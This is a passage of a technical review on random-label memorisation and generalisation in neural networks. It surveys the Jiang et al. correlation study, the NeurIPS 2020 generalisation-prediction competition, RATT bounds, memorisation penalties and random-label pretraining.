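Jiang and colleagues chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They trained the resulting $3^7 = 2{,}187$ CNNs on CIFAR-10. Five repetitions and a further set on SVHN brought the total to more than 10,000. They stopped each run when its training loss reached 0.01 and discarded the few networks that never reached it. If they had trained every network for the same number of epochs, the faster ones would have fitted the data more closely, and training loss alone would have predicted the generalisation gap.

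They compared about 40 measures, some from theory and some from earlier experiments. The last two rows below are the true gap with random noise added, not real predictors. They show how well an imperfect measurement of the gap itself would do.

| Measure | Overall $\tau$ | $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension (from a theoretical bound) | −0.251 | −0.154 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
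| Training steps to reach a loss of 0.1 | −0.264 | −0.279 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap, noise of 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 |
| True gap, noise of 5 points | 0.438 | 0.256 |

The best measure, sharpness, is based on how much the weights can change, in proportion to their size, before training error reaches about 10%. Its $\tau$ corresponds to ordering about 74% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Many norm-based measures correlated negatively with the gap.

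Networks with higher parameter counts and VC dimensions tended to have smaller generalisation gaps, the opposite of what these measures are meant to predict. Both measures depend only on the architecture, so they cannot distinguish networks that differ only in batch size or dropout. When only depth varied, their rank correlation with the gap was −0.909, meaning the deeper network had the smaller gap in about 95% of comparisons. When only width varied, the correlation was −0.171. Their conditional mutual information with the gap was 0.00, compared with 0.054 for sharpness.

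### What random-label capacity might have scored

The main comparison doesn't include a measure of how well networks fit random labels. VC dimension comes closest, since it also concerns the ability to fit arbitrary labels. The study shows how the generalisation gap changes with settings known to affect random-label capacity, which allows a rough guess at how well that capacity would have predicted the gap.

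Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that random-label capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. It would therefore probably have the same wrong sign as parameter count when depth or width varies. Dropout and weight decay point the other way. Both hinder the memorisation of random labels, and in the networks of Jiang and colleagues both usually went with a smaller gap, with coefficients of 0.969 for dropout and 0.735 for weight decay. If random-label capacity followed all four settings exactly and carried no information about the other three, its average would be

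$$\Psi = \frac{0.969 + 0.735 - 0.909 - 0.171}{7} \approx 0.09.$$

This estimate rests on assumptions rather than measurements, but it suggests that the sign of the relationship depends on what changes the capacity, since reducing it through regularisation tends to shrink the generalisation gap, while reducing it by making the network smaller does not.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only fairly small convolutional image classifiers on two datasets. Their results therefore cannot test the comparison between CNNs and MLPs, where the evidence against the simple hypothesis is strongest. Several earlier studies created differences in generalisation by training on different proportions of random labels. Jiang and colleagues avoided this method, warning that it changes the dataset artificially, so a measure that works in such studies may fail on ordinary networks.

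### The 2020 competition

A fair test of a predictor needs networks that its inventor has not seen. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes such a test, held at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Entrants submitted a program that received a trained network and its training data and returned a number meant to be larger for networks with larger generalisation gaps. The organisers scored the entries by conditional mutual information. They hid the optimiser and removed dropout layers from the networks so that entrants could not see directly how each one had been trained.

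*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) describes the collection as 550 networks in eight tasks. The networks within a task share a training dataset but differ in their hyperparameters. Four tasks were public and four decided the ranking. All the networks had a training accuracy of at least 99%, so ranking them by generalisation gap or by test accuracy gave the same result. This removes a confusion between the two measures that affects many other studies.

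The competition's weak baseline was VC dimension and its strong baseline was the true generalisation gap with added noise, according to a thread on its forum, *About the weak and strong baselines*. Natekar and Sharma won, and described their measures in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020). Their best measure combined how clearly the network's internal layers separate the classes with how accurately the network classifies blends of two training images from the same class.

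Scores on the public tasks were a poor guide to the final result. Mouton gives the following averages, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Entry | Public tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Winners, class separation and blended images | 19.9 | 22.9 |
| Winners, margins on blended images | 31.6 | 13.9 |
| Winners, margins on augmented images | 30.1 | 9.3 |
| Runners-up, robustness to altered images | 39.0 | 10.2 |

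The measure with the lowest public score did best on the held-out tasks. Mouton also reports that the winning solution lost 41% of its score and the runners-up lost 76%. The 41% figure does not match the table, so Mouton presumably compares different submissions there.

One reason for such falls is selection. Mežnar and Škrlj (2020), in *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Metric Learning*, defined seven simple metrics, each of which could count positively, negatively or not at all. They tried all 2,187 combinations on the public data, which contained only 150 networks across two tasks, and submitted the best, which came eighth. With so many combinations tried on so few networks, some will do well by luck.

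Two of their metrics required retraining each network for five epochs at several learning rates, so the competition allowed new training runs. An entrant could have retrained the networks on random labels, but none of the leading entries that Mouton describes used this approach.

The organisers released the whole collection of networks, and Mouton notes that later papers do not report results on the public and held-out tasks separately. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the measures in those papers would work on new networks or whether their designers tuned them to the released ones.

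### Why not use held-out data?

A much simpler predictor is the error on a few labelled examples not used in training. The noisy versions of the true gap in the study by Jiang and colleagues can be used to estimate how many examples are enough. The error measured on $N$ held-out images has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{E(1-E)/N}$, where $E$ is the true error. If $E$ is 15%, the standard deviation is 2 percentage points with about 320 images and 5 points with about 50.

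Judged by overall $\tau$, the best of about 40 measures therefore ranked the networks better than a test on 50 images would, but worse than a test on 320 images. Judged by $\Psi$, it did slightly better than the 320-image test. Testing a trained network on a few hundred images takes seconds, while measuring random-label capacity takes at least one new training run for every network.

Mouton describes another rival method, which trains an image generator on the training set and then tests each network's accuracy on the generated images. It averaged 50.9 on the public tasks, far above every entry in the table. But Mouton points out that it doesn't show which properties of a network make it generalise, and its designers could not adapt their generators well enough to two small held-out datasets.

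The competition's organisers gave two replies to this objection. First, where labelled data are scarce, setting some aside for testing lowers accuracy. One of the tasks had 2,040 training images of flowers in 102 classes, so holding back 320 would remove about a sixth of them. Second, they hoped that a reliable measure would help explain generalisation, which a test set cannot do. The effort of computing a random-label measure would have to be justified in the same way.

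### Curvature measures in 2025

Many of the promising measures concern the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, argue that researchers have been summarising curvature in the wrong way. If $h_1, h_2, \dots$ are the curvatures in different directions and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, their measure is the soft rank,

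$$\sum_i \frac{h_i}{h_i + \lambda}.$$

A direction with curvature far above $\lambda$ adds almost 1 to the soft rank, and a direction with curvature far below it adds almost nothing. The soft rank is therefore roughly the number of directions in which the data, rather than the weight decay, determine the weights. If $\lambda = 0.01$ and the curvatures are 100, 1 and 0.0001, the soft rank is about 2.0, and it stays there if the largest curvature rises to 1,000. The trace, a more common measure that sums the curvatures, would rise from 101 to 1,001.

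Shoham and colleagues trained two kinds of MLP and a small CNN on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using 5,000 to 20,000 training images and varying the weight decay, batch size and learning rate. The soft rank had a Kendall correlation of 0.84 with the generalisation gap, and a related measure, the log-determinant, had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.28 for the trace and 0.08 for the largest curvature.

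These coefficients are not comparable with the 0.484 for sharpness in the 2019 study. Shoham and colleagues varied the size of the training set, which strongly affects the gap, and they give one overall coefficient per measure without breaking it down by hyperparameter. Part of the 0.84 may come from easy comparisons, such as one between networks trained on 5,000 and 20,000 images. They also measure the gap in loss rather than in the share of misclassified examples. The soft rank predicted the gap less well for overfitted networks, meaning those that made few errors on the training set and were highly confident in their predictions there. Networks that can fit random labels fully are often overfitted in this sense on real labels.

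The soft rank is a property of the solution that training found on real labels. Like the PAC-Bayes measures, it can differ between two networks with the same capacity to fit random labels.

### Searching for architectures with random labels

Neural architecture search automates the design of networks. A program estimates how well each of many candidate architectures would perform and returns the best. The estimate normally requires real labels. Zhang, Hou and colleagues used random ones instead, because earlier research had found that search programs tend to select architectures that train quickly. The team reasoned that if ease of training is a large part of what makes an architecture good, a search could measure it directly, without meaningful labels.

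Training thousands of candidates separately would be too expensive, so the method trains a single large network, or supernet, that contains all of them:

1. Give every training image a random label and keep it fixed.
2. At each training step, pick one candidate at random and update only the weights it uses. Candidates that have parts in common share those weights.
3. For each candidate, join its weights into one long vector and measure the angle between the vector before training, $V_0$, and after training, $V_t$:

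$$\text{angle} = \arccos\frac{V_0 \cdot V_t}{\|V_0\|\,\|V_t\|}.$$

4. Search for the candidate with the largest angle, which they take as a sign of fast convergence, and train it from scratch on real labels.

They tested the ranking on NAS-Bench-201, a catalogue of 15,625 architectures with known accuracies. Each architecture assigns one of five operations to each of six connections, which gives $5^6$ combinations. ImageNet16-120 is a reduced version of ImageNet. The table shows Kendall's correlation between each ranking and the ranking by known accuracy.

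| Labels in the supernet | Ranked by | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Validation accuracy | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Real | Angle | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Random | Validation accuracy | 0.09 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Random | Angle | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

With random labels, the angle ranked the architectures better than the usual method did with real labels on two of the datasets, and slightly better on the third. Using real labels improved the angle's rankings further. Validation accuracy is useless with random labels because they have no pattern to learn.

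The random-label search selected architectures that reached 93.45% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, 70.71% on CIFAR-100 and 43.70% on ImageNet16-120. The usual search with real labels reached 92.11%, 66.89% and 40.80%, but it is a weak baseline, since picking the best of 100 random candidates did about as well. In a larger design space, the random-label search found a network with 76.0% accuracy on the full ImageNet, compared with 73.3% to 75.6% for five searches that used real labels. That network was larger than the others, and a version of comparable size reached 75.6%.

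### Whether the angle measures memorisation

One of the control experiments casts doubt on the explanation. Zhang, Hou and colleagues also drew new random labels at every training step, which no network can memorise. The architectures selected this way were slightly better than those selected with fixed labels on CIFAR-10 (93.65%) and CIFAR-100 (71.45%), but on ImageNet16-120 they fell to 27.51%, far below random search. So, at least on the CIFAR datasets, a large angle may show only that an architecture's weights move easily, not that it memorises quickly.

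Some training is necessary, however. Ranking architectures by their angles in an untrained supernet gave worse results than random search. Varying the number of random classes from 10 to 200 made little difference in most cases.

### What the result implies for the sign

The simplest form of the hypothesis is that networks that can fit more random labels have larger generalisation gaps. In architecture search, architectures that fit random labels more easily tend to perform better on real data. If every architecture had fitted its real training set perfectly, higher test accuracy would mean a smaller gap, and the relationship would be the opposite of the hypothesised one.

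However, the catalogue contains architectures with empty connections, and some of them probably underfit, so they can have a small generalisation gap despite poor accuracy. The correlations with test accuracy therefore don't establish whether the correlation with the gap is positive or negative.

The 2019 study offers some evidence on the gap, although it measured training speed on real labels. Networks that took more steps to reach a loss of 0.1 had smaller gaps overall. This relationship was strongest when only dropout varied, with a coefficient of −0.861 between steps and gap, because dropout slows training and also reduces overfitting. When only depth varied, the coefficient was +0.440, so the networks that trained faster had smaller gaps. That comparison is the closest to architecture search, and it agrees with the reversed sign. Faster training therefore goes with a smaller gap when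 a better architecture causes it, but with a larger gap when weaker regularisation does.

### Ranking 500 architectures without labels

Architecture search can also do without human labels by using tasks that still have a pattern to learn. In *Are Labels Necessary for Neural Architecture Search?*, Liu, Dollár and colleagues (2020) sampled 500 architectures from each of two design spaces and trained each one separately on tasks that a program can create from the images alone. The networks had to work out how far an image had been rotated, restore the colours of a grey image, or identify how an image's pieces had been shuffled. They then compared each architecture's accuracy on these tasks, measured on held-out images, with its accuracy on ordinary classification.

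Spearman's rank correlation between accuracy on the artificial task and accuracy on the real one was typically above 0.8, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It remained around 0.8 when the artificial task used CIFAR-10 and the real one used ImageNet. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 with real labels, the usual stand-in for ImageNet accuracy, had a correlation of 0.90 with it in one of the design spaces. Spearman's coefficient is usually higher than Kendall's. If the accuracies follow a normal distribution, a Spearman coefficient of 0.8 corresponds to a Kendall coefficient of about 0.6, which is not far above the 0.5 from random labels.

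The two studies support different claims. Liu and colleagues used tasks whose correct answers depend on the image, so a network must generalise to do well, and their result shows that architectures good at one visual task tend to be good at another. A network cannot generalise on random labels, so their success in identifying good architectures suggests that much of the difference between candidates is how easily they train. This holds at least within design spaces that experts have already filled with reasonable components, which exclude, for example, an MLP that trains easily but suits photographs badly.

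### The label recorder method

Neither the large correlation studies nor architecture search measures how many random labels a model can store. Rong, Khant and colleagues, in *The Label Recorder Method* (2021), propose a simple way to do this for any classifier: train it on randomised data, test it on the same data, and record the accuracy. They relate the score to a rote memoriser, which stores $m$ of $d$ examples and guesses the rest. With two equally common labels, its expected accuracy is

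$$a = \frac{m}{d} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{m}{d}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = d\,(2a - 1).$$

The factor $2a - 1$ also appears in the Rademacher complexity, but there $a$ is the best possible accuracy rather than the accuracy that training reaches.

Rong and colleagues applied the method to 21 settings of standard models other than neural networks. They used 300 images of the digits 0 and 1, shuffled the labels, and repeated each test 500 times. The last column shows the result of applying their formula to the scores.

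| Model | Score | Implied capacity (examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.52 | 12 |
| Logistic regression | 0.66 | 96 |
| Decision tree, depth 6 | 0.79 | 174 |
| Decision tree, depth 16 | 1.00 | 300 or more |
| Nearest neighbour, 1 neighbour | 1.00 | 300 or more |
| Nearest neighbours, 6 neighbours | 0.65 | 90 |

Stronger regularisation lowered the scores, as it should. But a model's implied capacity can also depend on the size of the dataset and on the inputs. A classifier that takes a vote among six neighbours scores about 0.656 on random data of any size, so its implied capacity grows in proportion to the dataset, from 94 of 300 examples to 1,560 of 5,000. Quadratic discriminant analysis, which separates classes with curved boundaries, scored 0.63 on the shuffled digits and 1.00 on synthetic random data.

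For a neural network, the score is its training accuracy on random labels. This accuracy reaches about 100%, as it did in Zhang, Bengio and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, unless the dataset is too large for the network to memorise.

Rong and colleagues did not compare the scores with generalisation gaps. They suggest that neural networks may often outperform standard methods because they are better at recording labels, which would again be the opposite of what the simple hypothesis predicts. But in their own table, a deep decision tree and the one-nearest-neighbour method also record every label, which is a reason for caution about this explanation.

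## Training on real and random labels together

Comparing many networks can show that random-label fit and the generalisation gap are correlated, but not that one affects the other. To test for an effect, researchers have to change how much a network memorises while it learns a real task, and then measure the gap again. Some give every training image a random label as well as its real one. Others mix randomly labelled images into the training set, or train on random labels before switching to real ones.

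### A second output for random labels

Becker and colleagues give each training image two labels, its real one and a random one that stays fixed throughout training. The early and middle layers of the network, called the feature extractor, turn the image into a list of numbers. The usual output layer predicts the real label from this list, and a second one, the random label prediction head, predicts the random label from the same list.

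Let $p$ be the probability that the usual output gives to the image's real label, and $q$ the probability that the head gives to the image's random label. Training uses three losses, each of which updates only some parts of the network.

| Loss | Formula | Parts it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | $-\ln p$ | Feature extractor and usual output layer |
| Random label | $-\ln q$ | Random-label head only |
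| Memorisation penalty | $-\lambda \ln(1-q)$ | Feature extractor only |

If the penalty strength $\lambda$ is zero, the head has no effect on the rest of the network and only measures it. If $\lambda$ is positive, the head learns to recover random labels from the features while the feature extractor learns features that make this harder. The penalty is $2.3\lambda$ for $q = 0.9$ but only $0.01\lambda$ for $q = 0.01$, so it acts mainly on images that the head recognises with confidence. (The paper prints the penalty without its minus sign, which would reward memorisation, but the description and the results fit the version given here.)

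Without the penalty, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's real labels learned features from which the head predicted about 70% of the random labels. Guessing would have been right 0.001% of the time, since there were 100,000 possible random labels. Only the head had trained on random labels, so the features must have contained enough information to tell most of the images apart. This information came from learning the real task, because a head that Becker and colleagues trained on the features of an untrained network could not fit the random labels.

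The head's accuracy also correlated strongly with the network's capacity to fit random labels when Becker and colleagues varied the width of a CNN on CIFAR-100. They measured that capacity as the accuracy the whole network reached when it trained only on random labels. Dropout, weight decay and label smoothing all lowered the head's accuracy.

However, a network whose features identify an image may not have relied on that identity to get the real label right. Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang measure reliance more directly, by how much more often networks classify an image correctly when it was in their training set than when it was not. Across the images of CIFAR-100, the correlation between their score and the head's accuracy was only 0.08. Becker and colleagues reply that the Feldman–Zhang score measures generalisation, because it depends on whether the other training images are enough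 to classify this one. Under either definition of memorisation, penalising the head's accuracy may remove information that the network was not using.

### Opposite results on ImageNet and CIFAR-100

A strong enough penalty reduced the head's accuracy to chance on both datasets. On ImageNet, the best penalty strength raised the vision transformer's test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5% and lowered its training accuracy. Both changes narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, as the simple hypothesis predicts. Ten parallel heads, each with its own set of random labels, raised test accuracy further, to 69.2%.

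On CIFAR-100, a CNN kept its training accuracy under the penalty, but its test accuracy fell even when the penalty was weak. The gap between training and test accuracy therefore widened as memorisation decreased. The same happened to a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, so the difference comes from the datasets, not the architectures.

Becker and Risse (2024), in *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric*, had already tried a similar penalty on CIFAR-100. Their version used a separate random-label head for each real class and pushed each head towards equal probabilities for all random labels. It reduced memorisation but did not improve test accuracy.

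The gain on ImageNet might have come simply from adding an extra loss, which can change the scale of the features or the course of training. To check this, Becker and colleagues reshuffled the random labels at every epoch, so the head could not learn them but the penalty still applied. Test accuracy did not improve, and it fell when the penalty was strong. The gain therefore depends on labels that the network can memorise.

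### The undersampling explanation

Becker and colleagues suggest that suppressing memorisation helps only if the training set covers each class well. Suppression makes the network rely on features that many images of a class share, and leaves atypical or mislabelled images unfitted. If a class has few images, the features they share may be accidental. For example, a handful of photographs of one dog breed might all have been taken on grass. A network that has memorised the photographs can still recognise a new dog that resembles one of them, while a network that relies on the grass cannot. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, and CIFAR-100 has 500.

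Becker and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways:

- **Smaller training sets.** They trained the vision transformer on fractions of ImageNet. Smaller fractions led to more memorisation, but the penalty improved test accuracy only when the network trained on a large share of the dataset.
- **Wrong labels.** They replaced 10% of the ImageNet labels with random ones. The penalty lowered training accuracy on these images, left it high on the others, and substantially improved test accuracy.
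- **Rare classes.** ImageNet-LT is a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few training images. Under the penalty, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images. Among the larger classes, accuracy rose in some and not in others.

The results on smaller training sets are the strongest evidence against the simple hypothesis. If memorisation caused the gap, suppressing it should have helped most where there was most memorisation. The results on rare classes agree with the theory that, in long-tailed data, memorising unusual examples is sometimes necessary for good accuracy.

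Undersampling may not be the whole explanation. CIFAR-100's test set contains near-copies of some training images, so memorising those images directly helps test accuracy. The penalty did less harm on a version of the dataset that replaced these copies with new images. Suppressing memorisation also did not improve test accuracy for a language model that classified questions from Yahoo! Answers, and Becker and colleagues did not test whether that dataset is undersampled.

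### Memorisation moves to earlier layers

The penalty does not remove all memorisation, because it acts only on the features its head receives. Becker and colleagues attached a measuring head to each of the vision transformer's 12 layers and applied the penalty to the last one. The heads' accuracy fell at layers 10 to 12, most sharply at layer 12, but rose at layers 2 to 6. Becker and Risse had warned that their own method would not detect such a shift.

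Information about the real classes also moved to earlier layers. When Becker and colleagues attached ordinary classifiers to every layer, those at layers 10 and 11 had higher test accuracy than the one at layer 12. They suggest that the network turns information about individual images into information about classes before the penalised layer, so the last head no longer detects the information about individual images.

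Applying the penalty at all 12 layers suppressed memorisation throughout the network but did not improve test accuracy. Becker and colleagues think this penalty is too harsh, since early layers may need detailed information about an image to compute anything useful. The result also makes the 1.5-point gain harder to interpret, because the penalty helped when it moved memorisation elsewhere but not when it suppressed memorisation everywhere. The gain may therefore come from where the network stores information about individual images rather than from how much it stores.

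Another test suggests that the penalty changes a network's behaviour only a little. An attacker who sees only a network's outputs tries to guess whether an image was in its training set, and random guesses would be right half the time. The attack succeeded 64.3% of the time against the ordinary vision transformer and 62.3% against the one with the best penalty strength.

### A guarantee from added random labels

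Random labels can also help to certify that a particular network generalises well. *RATT* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) describes a method called "Randomly Assign, Train and Track", which uses $n$ examples with real labels and a smaller set of $m$ unlabelled examples. The researcher gives the unlabelled examples random labels, trains the network on both sets together, and tracks its error on each. If the network fits the real labels well and the random ones hardly better than chance, its error on new data must be low.

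For two classes, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$E_{\text{new}} \le E_{\text{real}} + 1 - 2E_{\text{rand}} + \left(\sqrt{2}\,E_{\text{rand}} + 2 + \frac{m}{2n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $E_{\text{real}}$ and $E_{\text{rand}}$ are the network's errors on the really and randomly labelled parts of its training set. The last term accounts for chance in the sampling.

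Suppose a network mislabels 2% of the real part and 47% of the random part. The main terms give $0.02 + 1 - 0.94 = 0.08$. With 40,000 real and 8,000 random examples and 90% confidence, the sampling term adds about 0.06, so the error on new data is at most about 14%. Each additional percentage point of error on the random part would lower the sum of the main terms by two points. If the network fits all the random labels, $E_{\text{rand}}$ is zero and the bound exceeds 100%.

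### Why the guarantee holds

With two classes, about half of the random labels are correct by chance. These correctly labelled examples look exactly like the real part of the training set, so the network's error on them should also be about 2%. Its error on the random part as a whole is 47%, so its error on the wrong labels must be about 92%, because 2% and 92% average to 47%. The network has therefore reproduced only about 8% of the wrong labels.

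Training pushes the network towards the wrong labels in its training data, so it should reproduce wrong labels at least as often on those examples as on new ones. With two classes, every error on a new image gives it the one wrong label. The error on new images is therefore at most about 8%, plus the allowance for sampling.

Garg and colleagues prove that training pushes the network towards the wrong labels, for a learner that returns the classifier with the fewest errors on the whole training set. They compare this classifier with a hypothetical second one. The second classifier has the fewest errors on a version of the training set in which the full population of wrongly labelled examples replaces the sampled ones. Each classifier therefore makes no more errors than the other on its own data. The second classifier does not depend on which wrongly labelled examples were drawn, so its error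 on them is close to its error on the population. The errors on the correctly labelled examples cancel out of the comparison. The learner's classifier therefore disagrees with wrong labels no more often in its training set than in the population, apart from sampling error.

$1 - 2E_{\text{rand}}$ equals $2a - 1$, where $a$ is the accuracy on random labels. Rademacher complexity has the same formula, but there $a$ is the accuracy of the function in the class that best fits the random labels, whereas here it is the accuracy of one trained network that also had to fit real labels. Garg and colleagues prove that, apart from a sampling term, $1 - 2E_{\text{rand}}$ never exceeds the Rademacher complexity. The RATT bound can therefore be informative even for a network that could fit any labels, if training stops before the network has fitted the random ones.

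### How tight the bound is for neural networks

Gradient descent does not directly minimise the number of training errors, so the proof does not cover ordinary networks. Garg and colleagues extend it to linear models trained by gradient descent on squared loss, provided that leaving out one training example changes few predictions on average. The extension also covers very wide networks that behave like linear models. For other deep networks, they assume, without proving it, that the error on wrongly labelled training examples is no higher than on new wrongly labelled data, apart from sampling variation. This assumption seems mild for networks that can memorise, and the resulting bound held in all their experiments.

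Garg and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Their method predicted an accuracy of at least 79.8%, and the actual accuracy was 88.0%. The best accuracy they reached by training only on the real labels was 92.5%.

They also tested ten-class tasks, for which the table gives lower bounds on accuracy. The third column subtracts the sampling term, which was 30.7 points at 90% confidence.

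| Network and dataset | Bound without sampling term | Full bound | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 93.1% | 62.4% | 97.4% |
| ResNet, MNIST | 96.8% | 66.1% | 98.8% |
| MLP, CIFAR-10 | 48.4% | 17.7% | 54.2% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 76.4% | 45.7% | 88.9% |

The main terms of the guarantee follow the measured accuracy fairly closely, but the full guarantee is much weaker. For the MLP on CIFAR-10, it is not far above the 10% accuracy of random guessing.

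The bound also gets worse as the number of classes $k$ grows, because the general theorem has $ka - 1$ in place of $2a - 1$. With 100 classes, the bound becomes vacuous if a network fits 2% of the random labels instead of the 1% expected by chance. Garg and colleagues found only vacuous bounds on CIFAR-100.

RATT works best early in training, since networks tend to learn shared patterns before they memorise wrong labels. As the network later fits the random labels, the bound becomes vacuous, although the network may still be improving. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports an experiment with 5,600 correctly labelled pictures of cats and dogs and 1,400 with random labels. At the two larger capacities tested, the deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after they had fitted all the random labels. So although RATT can certify a network that fits the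 random labels poorly, a close fit to them is not evidence that a network generalises badly.

### Training that corrects its own labels

The amount of noise that a network memorises also depends on whether training keeps asking it to reproduce the noise. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, let the network's own predictions gradually replace the labels. Training is ordinary for the first 60 epochs. After that, every time an image comes up, the procedure updates its target $t$, which starts out as the given label, by

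$$t \leftarrow 0.9\,t + 0.1\,p,$$

where $p$ is the network's current list of class probabilities. If the network consistently gives almost no probability to the original label, the label's share of the target falls below half after seven epochs, since $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$. The loss also gives each image a weight equal to the largest entry in its target, so images without a clear target count for less.

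With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels replaced at random, self-adaptive training reached a test accuracy of 92.6%, compared with 81.8% for ordinary training with early stopping. The final targets matched the original correct labels for 94.6% of the training images. Test accuracy was still 92.5% without the example weights but only 72.0% without the moving average that updates the targets, so nearly all of the benefit came from the changing targets. Huang and colleagues also found a smaller gap between training and validation accuracy than with ordinary training at every level of noise, including none. On ImageNet with its original labels, test accuracy rose only from 76.8% to 77.2%.

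Self-adaptive training also removed the peak of double descent. Huang and colleagues trained ResNets of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise. Ordinary training produced the peak, but with self-adaptive training the test error fell steadily as the networks grew. They conclude that the peak may come from overfitting noise. Extremely small networks did worse with the method, because their own predictions were too poor to learn from.

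Chiu, Wang and Kominers (2020), in *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion*, applied the method to CIFAR-10 with entirely random labels.

| Training procedure | Training accuracy, random labels | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that fit all training labels | 100% | 90 |
| Mixup (training on blends of two images) | 12.1% | 2.1 |
| Self-adaptive training | 10.2% | 0.2 |

Under self-adaptive training, every image's target probabilities drifted towards about 10% for each class, and the network gave all test images the same label. Chiu and colleagues take this as evidence that the method has low Rademacher complexity, and hope that someone can use it to prove that such networks generalise.

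This experiment alone is not enough for such a proof. When it trains on other labels, the procedure might return a function that happens to match these random labels better, and Rademacher complexity would count that function too. The result also depends on the 60 ordinary epochs being too few for the network to memorise the labels. If it had memorised them by then, its predictions would presumably have reproduced the random labels instead of replacing them.

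The experiment shows that changing the training procedure can reduce training accuracy on random labels from 100% to chance, even with the same architecture. The generalisation gap on real labels also shrinks, and both often fall with weight decay and dropout too. Part of the reduction in the gap comes from lower training accuracy, because the method leaves some training labels unfitted by design.

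Self-adaptive training also harms rare classes. Chiu and colleagues trained networks on 4,500 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and about 500, 190 or 45 images of automobiles. Self-adaptive and ordinary training were about equally accurate on automobiles until epoch 60. After that, the accuracy of self-adaptive training fell, drastically in the two more unbalanced cases, as the targets of the automobile images shifted towards "airplane". A procedure that ignores a few unusual labels as probable mistakes will also tend to ignore correct labels from a rare class.

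### What a network learns from random labels

Training a network on random labels can change how quickly it learns afterwards. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained a 16-layer CNN on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then continued on 25,000 different images with either real or new random labels. In one setting, the network learned the second set faster because of the earlier training, whether that set's labels were real or random. With a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes, the earlier training slowed learning. Across a large set of experiments, pretraining on random labels very often sped up later learning and rarely slowed it.

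Pretraining tends to enlarge the weights, which alone can change the speed of later training. Maennel and colleagues therefore shrank the weights back to their original overall size before the second stage, and the speed-up remained.

They trace it to the early layers. The small patches of pixels that the first layer receives vary more in some directions than in others. For example, neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so patches differ more in overall brightness than in fine checkerboard patterns. Maennel and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed inputs with mean zero, training on random labels aligns the first layer's weights with these directions. That is, each eigenvector of the inputs' covariance matrix, which records how the input values vary together, is also an eigenvector of the weights' covariance matrix.

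The proof uses symmetry. If a rotation leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged, it also leaves the distribution of the trained weights unchanged, because the random starting weights have no preferred direction and the labels are unrelated to the inputs.

To test whether this alignment explains the speed-up, Maennel and colleagues replaced the pretrained filters of a simple CNN with new random ones that had the same covariance. The new filters contained no record of any individual image or label, but they reproduced almost all of the speed-up. A network trained on random labels therefore learns general facts about what images look like, as well as memorising the labels.

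The slowdown comes from the later layers, which become specialised to the images and labels of the first stage. After the switch to new data, many units in these layers output zero for almost every image, so the network has less usable capacity for the second task. This effect was smaller in wider networks.

*Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) reports that, after a warm-up period, one epoch of training on a first set of random labels saved about one epoch on a second set. Pretraining on images of random pixels also helped, and over some range it was more efficient than the same amount of training on the second set itself. The time a network needs to fit random labels therefore depends on its previous training as well as its architecture. In the experiments of Maennel and colleagues, final test accuracy on real labels was lower after pretraining on random labels, both when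 pretraining sped up learning and when it slowed it, so learning speed did not indicate how well the network would generalise.

### Reaching a poor solution on real labels

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, found a much larger loss of test accuracy when they used the same images in both stages of training. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random portion of the pixels in each copy, and gave every copy its own random label. They trained the network until it fitted these labels, then trained it on the original images with their real labels.

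With plain stochastic gradient descent, an 18-layer ResNet fitted all the real CIFAR-10 training labels whether or not it had first been trained on random labels. Its test accuracy was 84.8% from an ordinary random start and 56.0% after random labels, so the generalisation gap grew from 15 to 44 points. On CIFAR-100, some networks lost up to 40 points. The architecture, the real training data and the training error were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the solution that training reached.

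The distance the weights moved during training suggests how this happens. Liu and colleagues measured it as the length of the change in the weights divided by the length of the final weights. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, it was 0.95 when training started from random weights and 0.21 when training started from weights that had fitted random labels. In the second case, gradient descent made a small correction, just enough to fit the real labels, and kept most of the complicated solution it started from.

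Standard additions to the training procedure repaired the damage.

| Training on real labels | Test accuracy, random start | Test accuracy, after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

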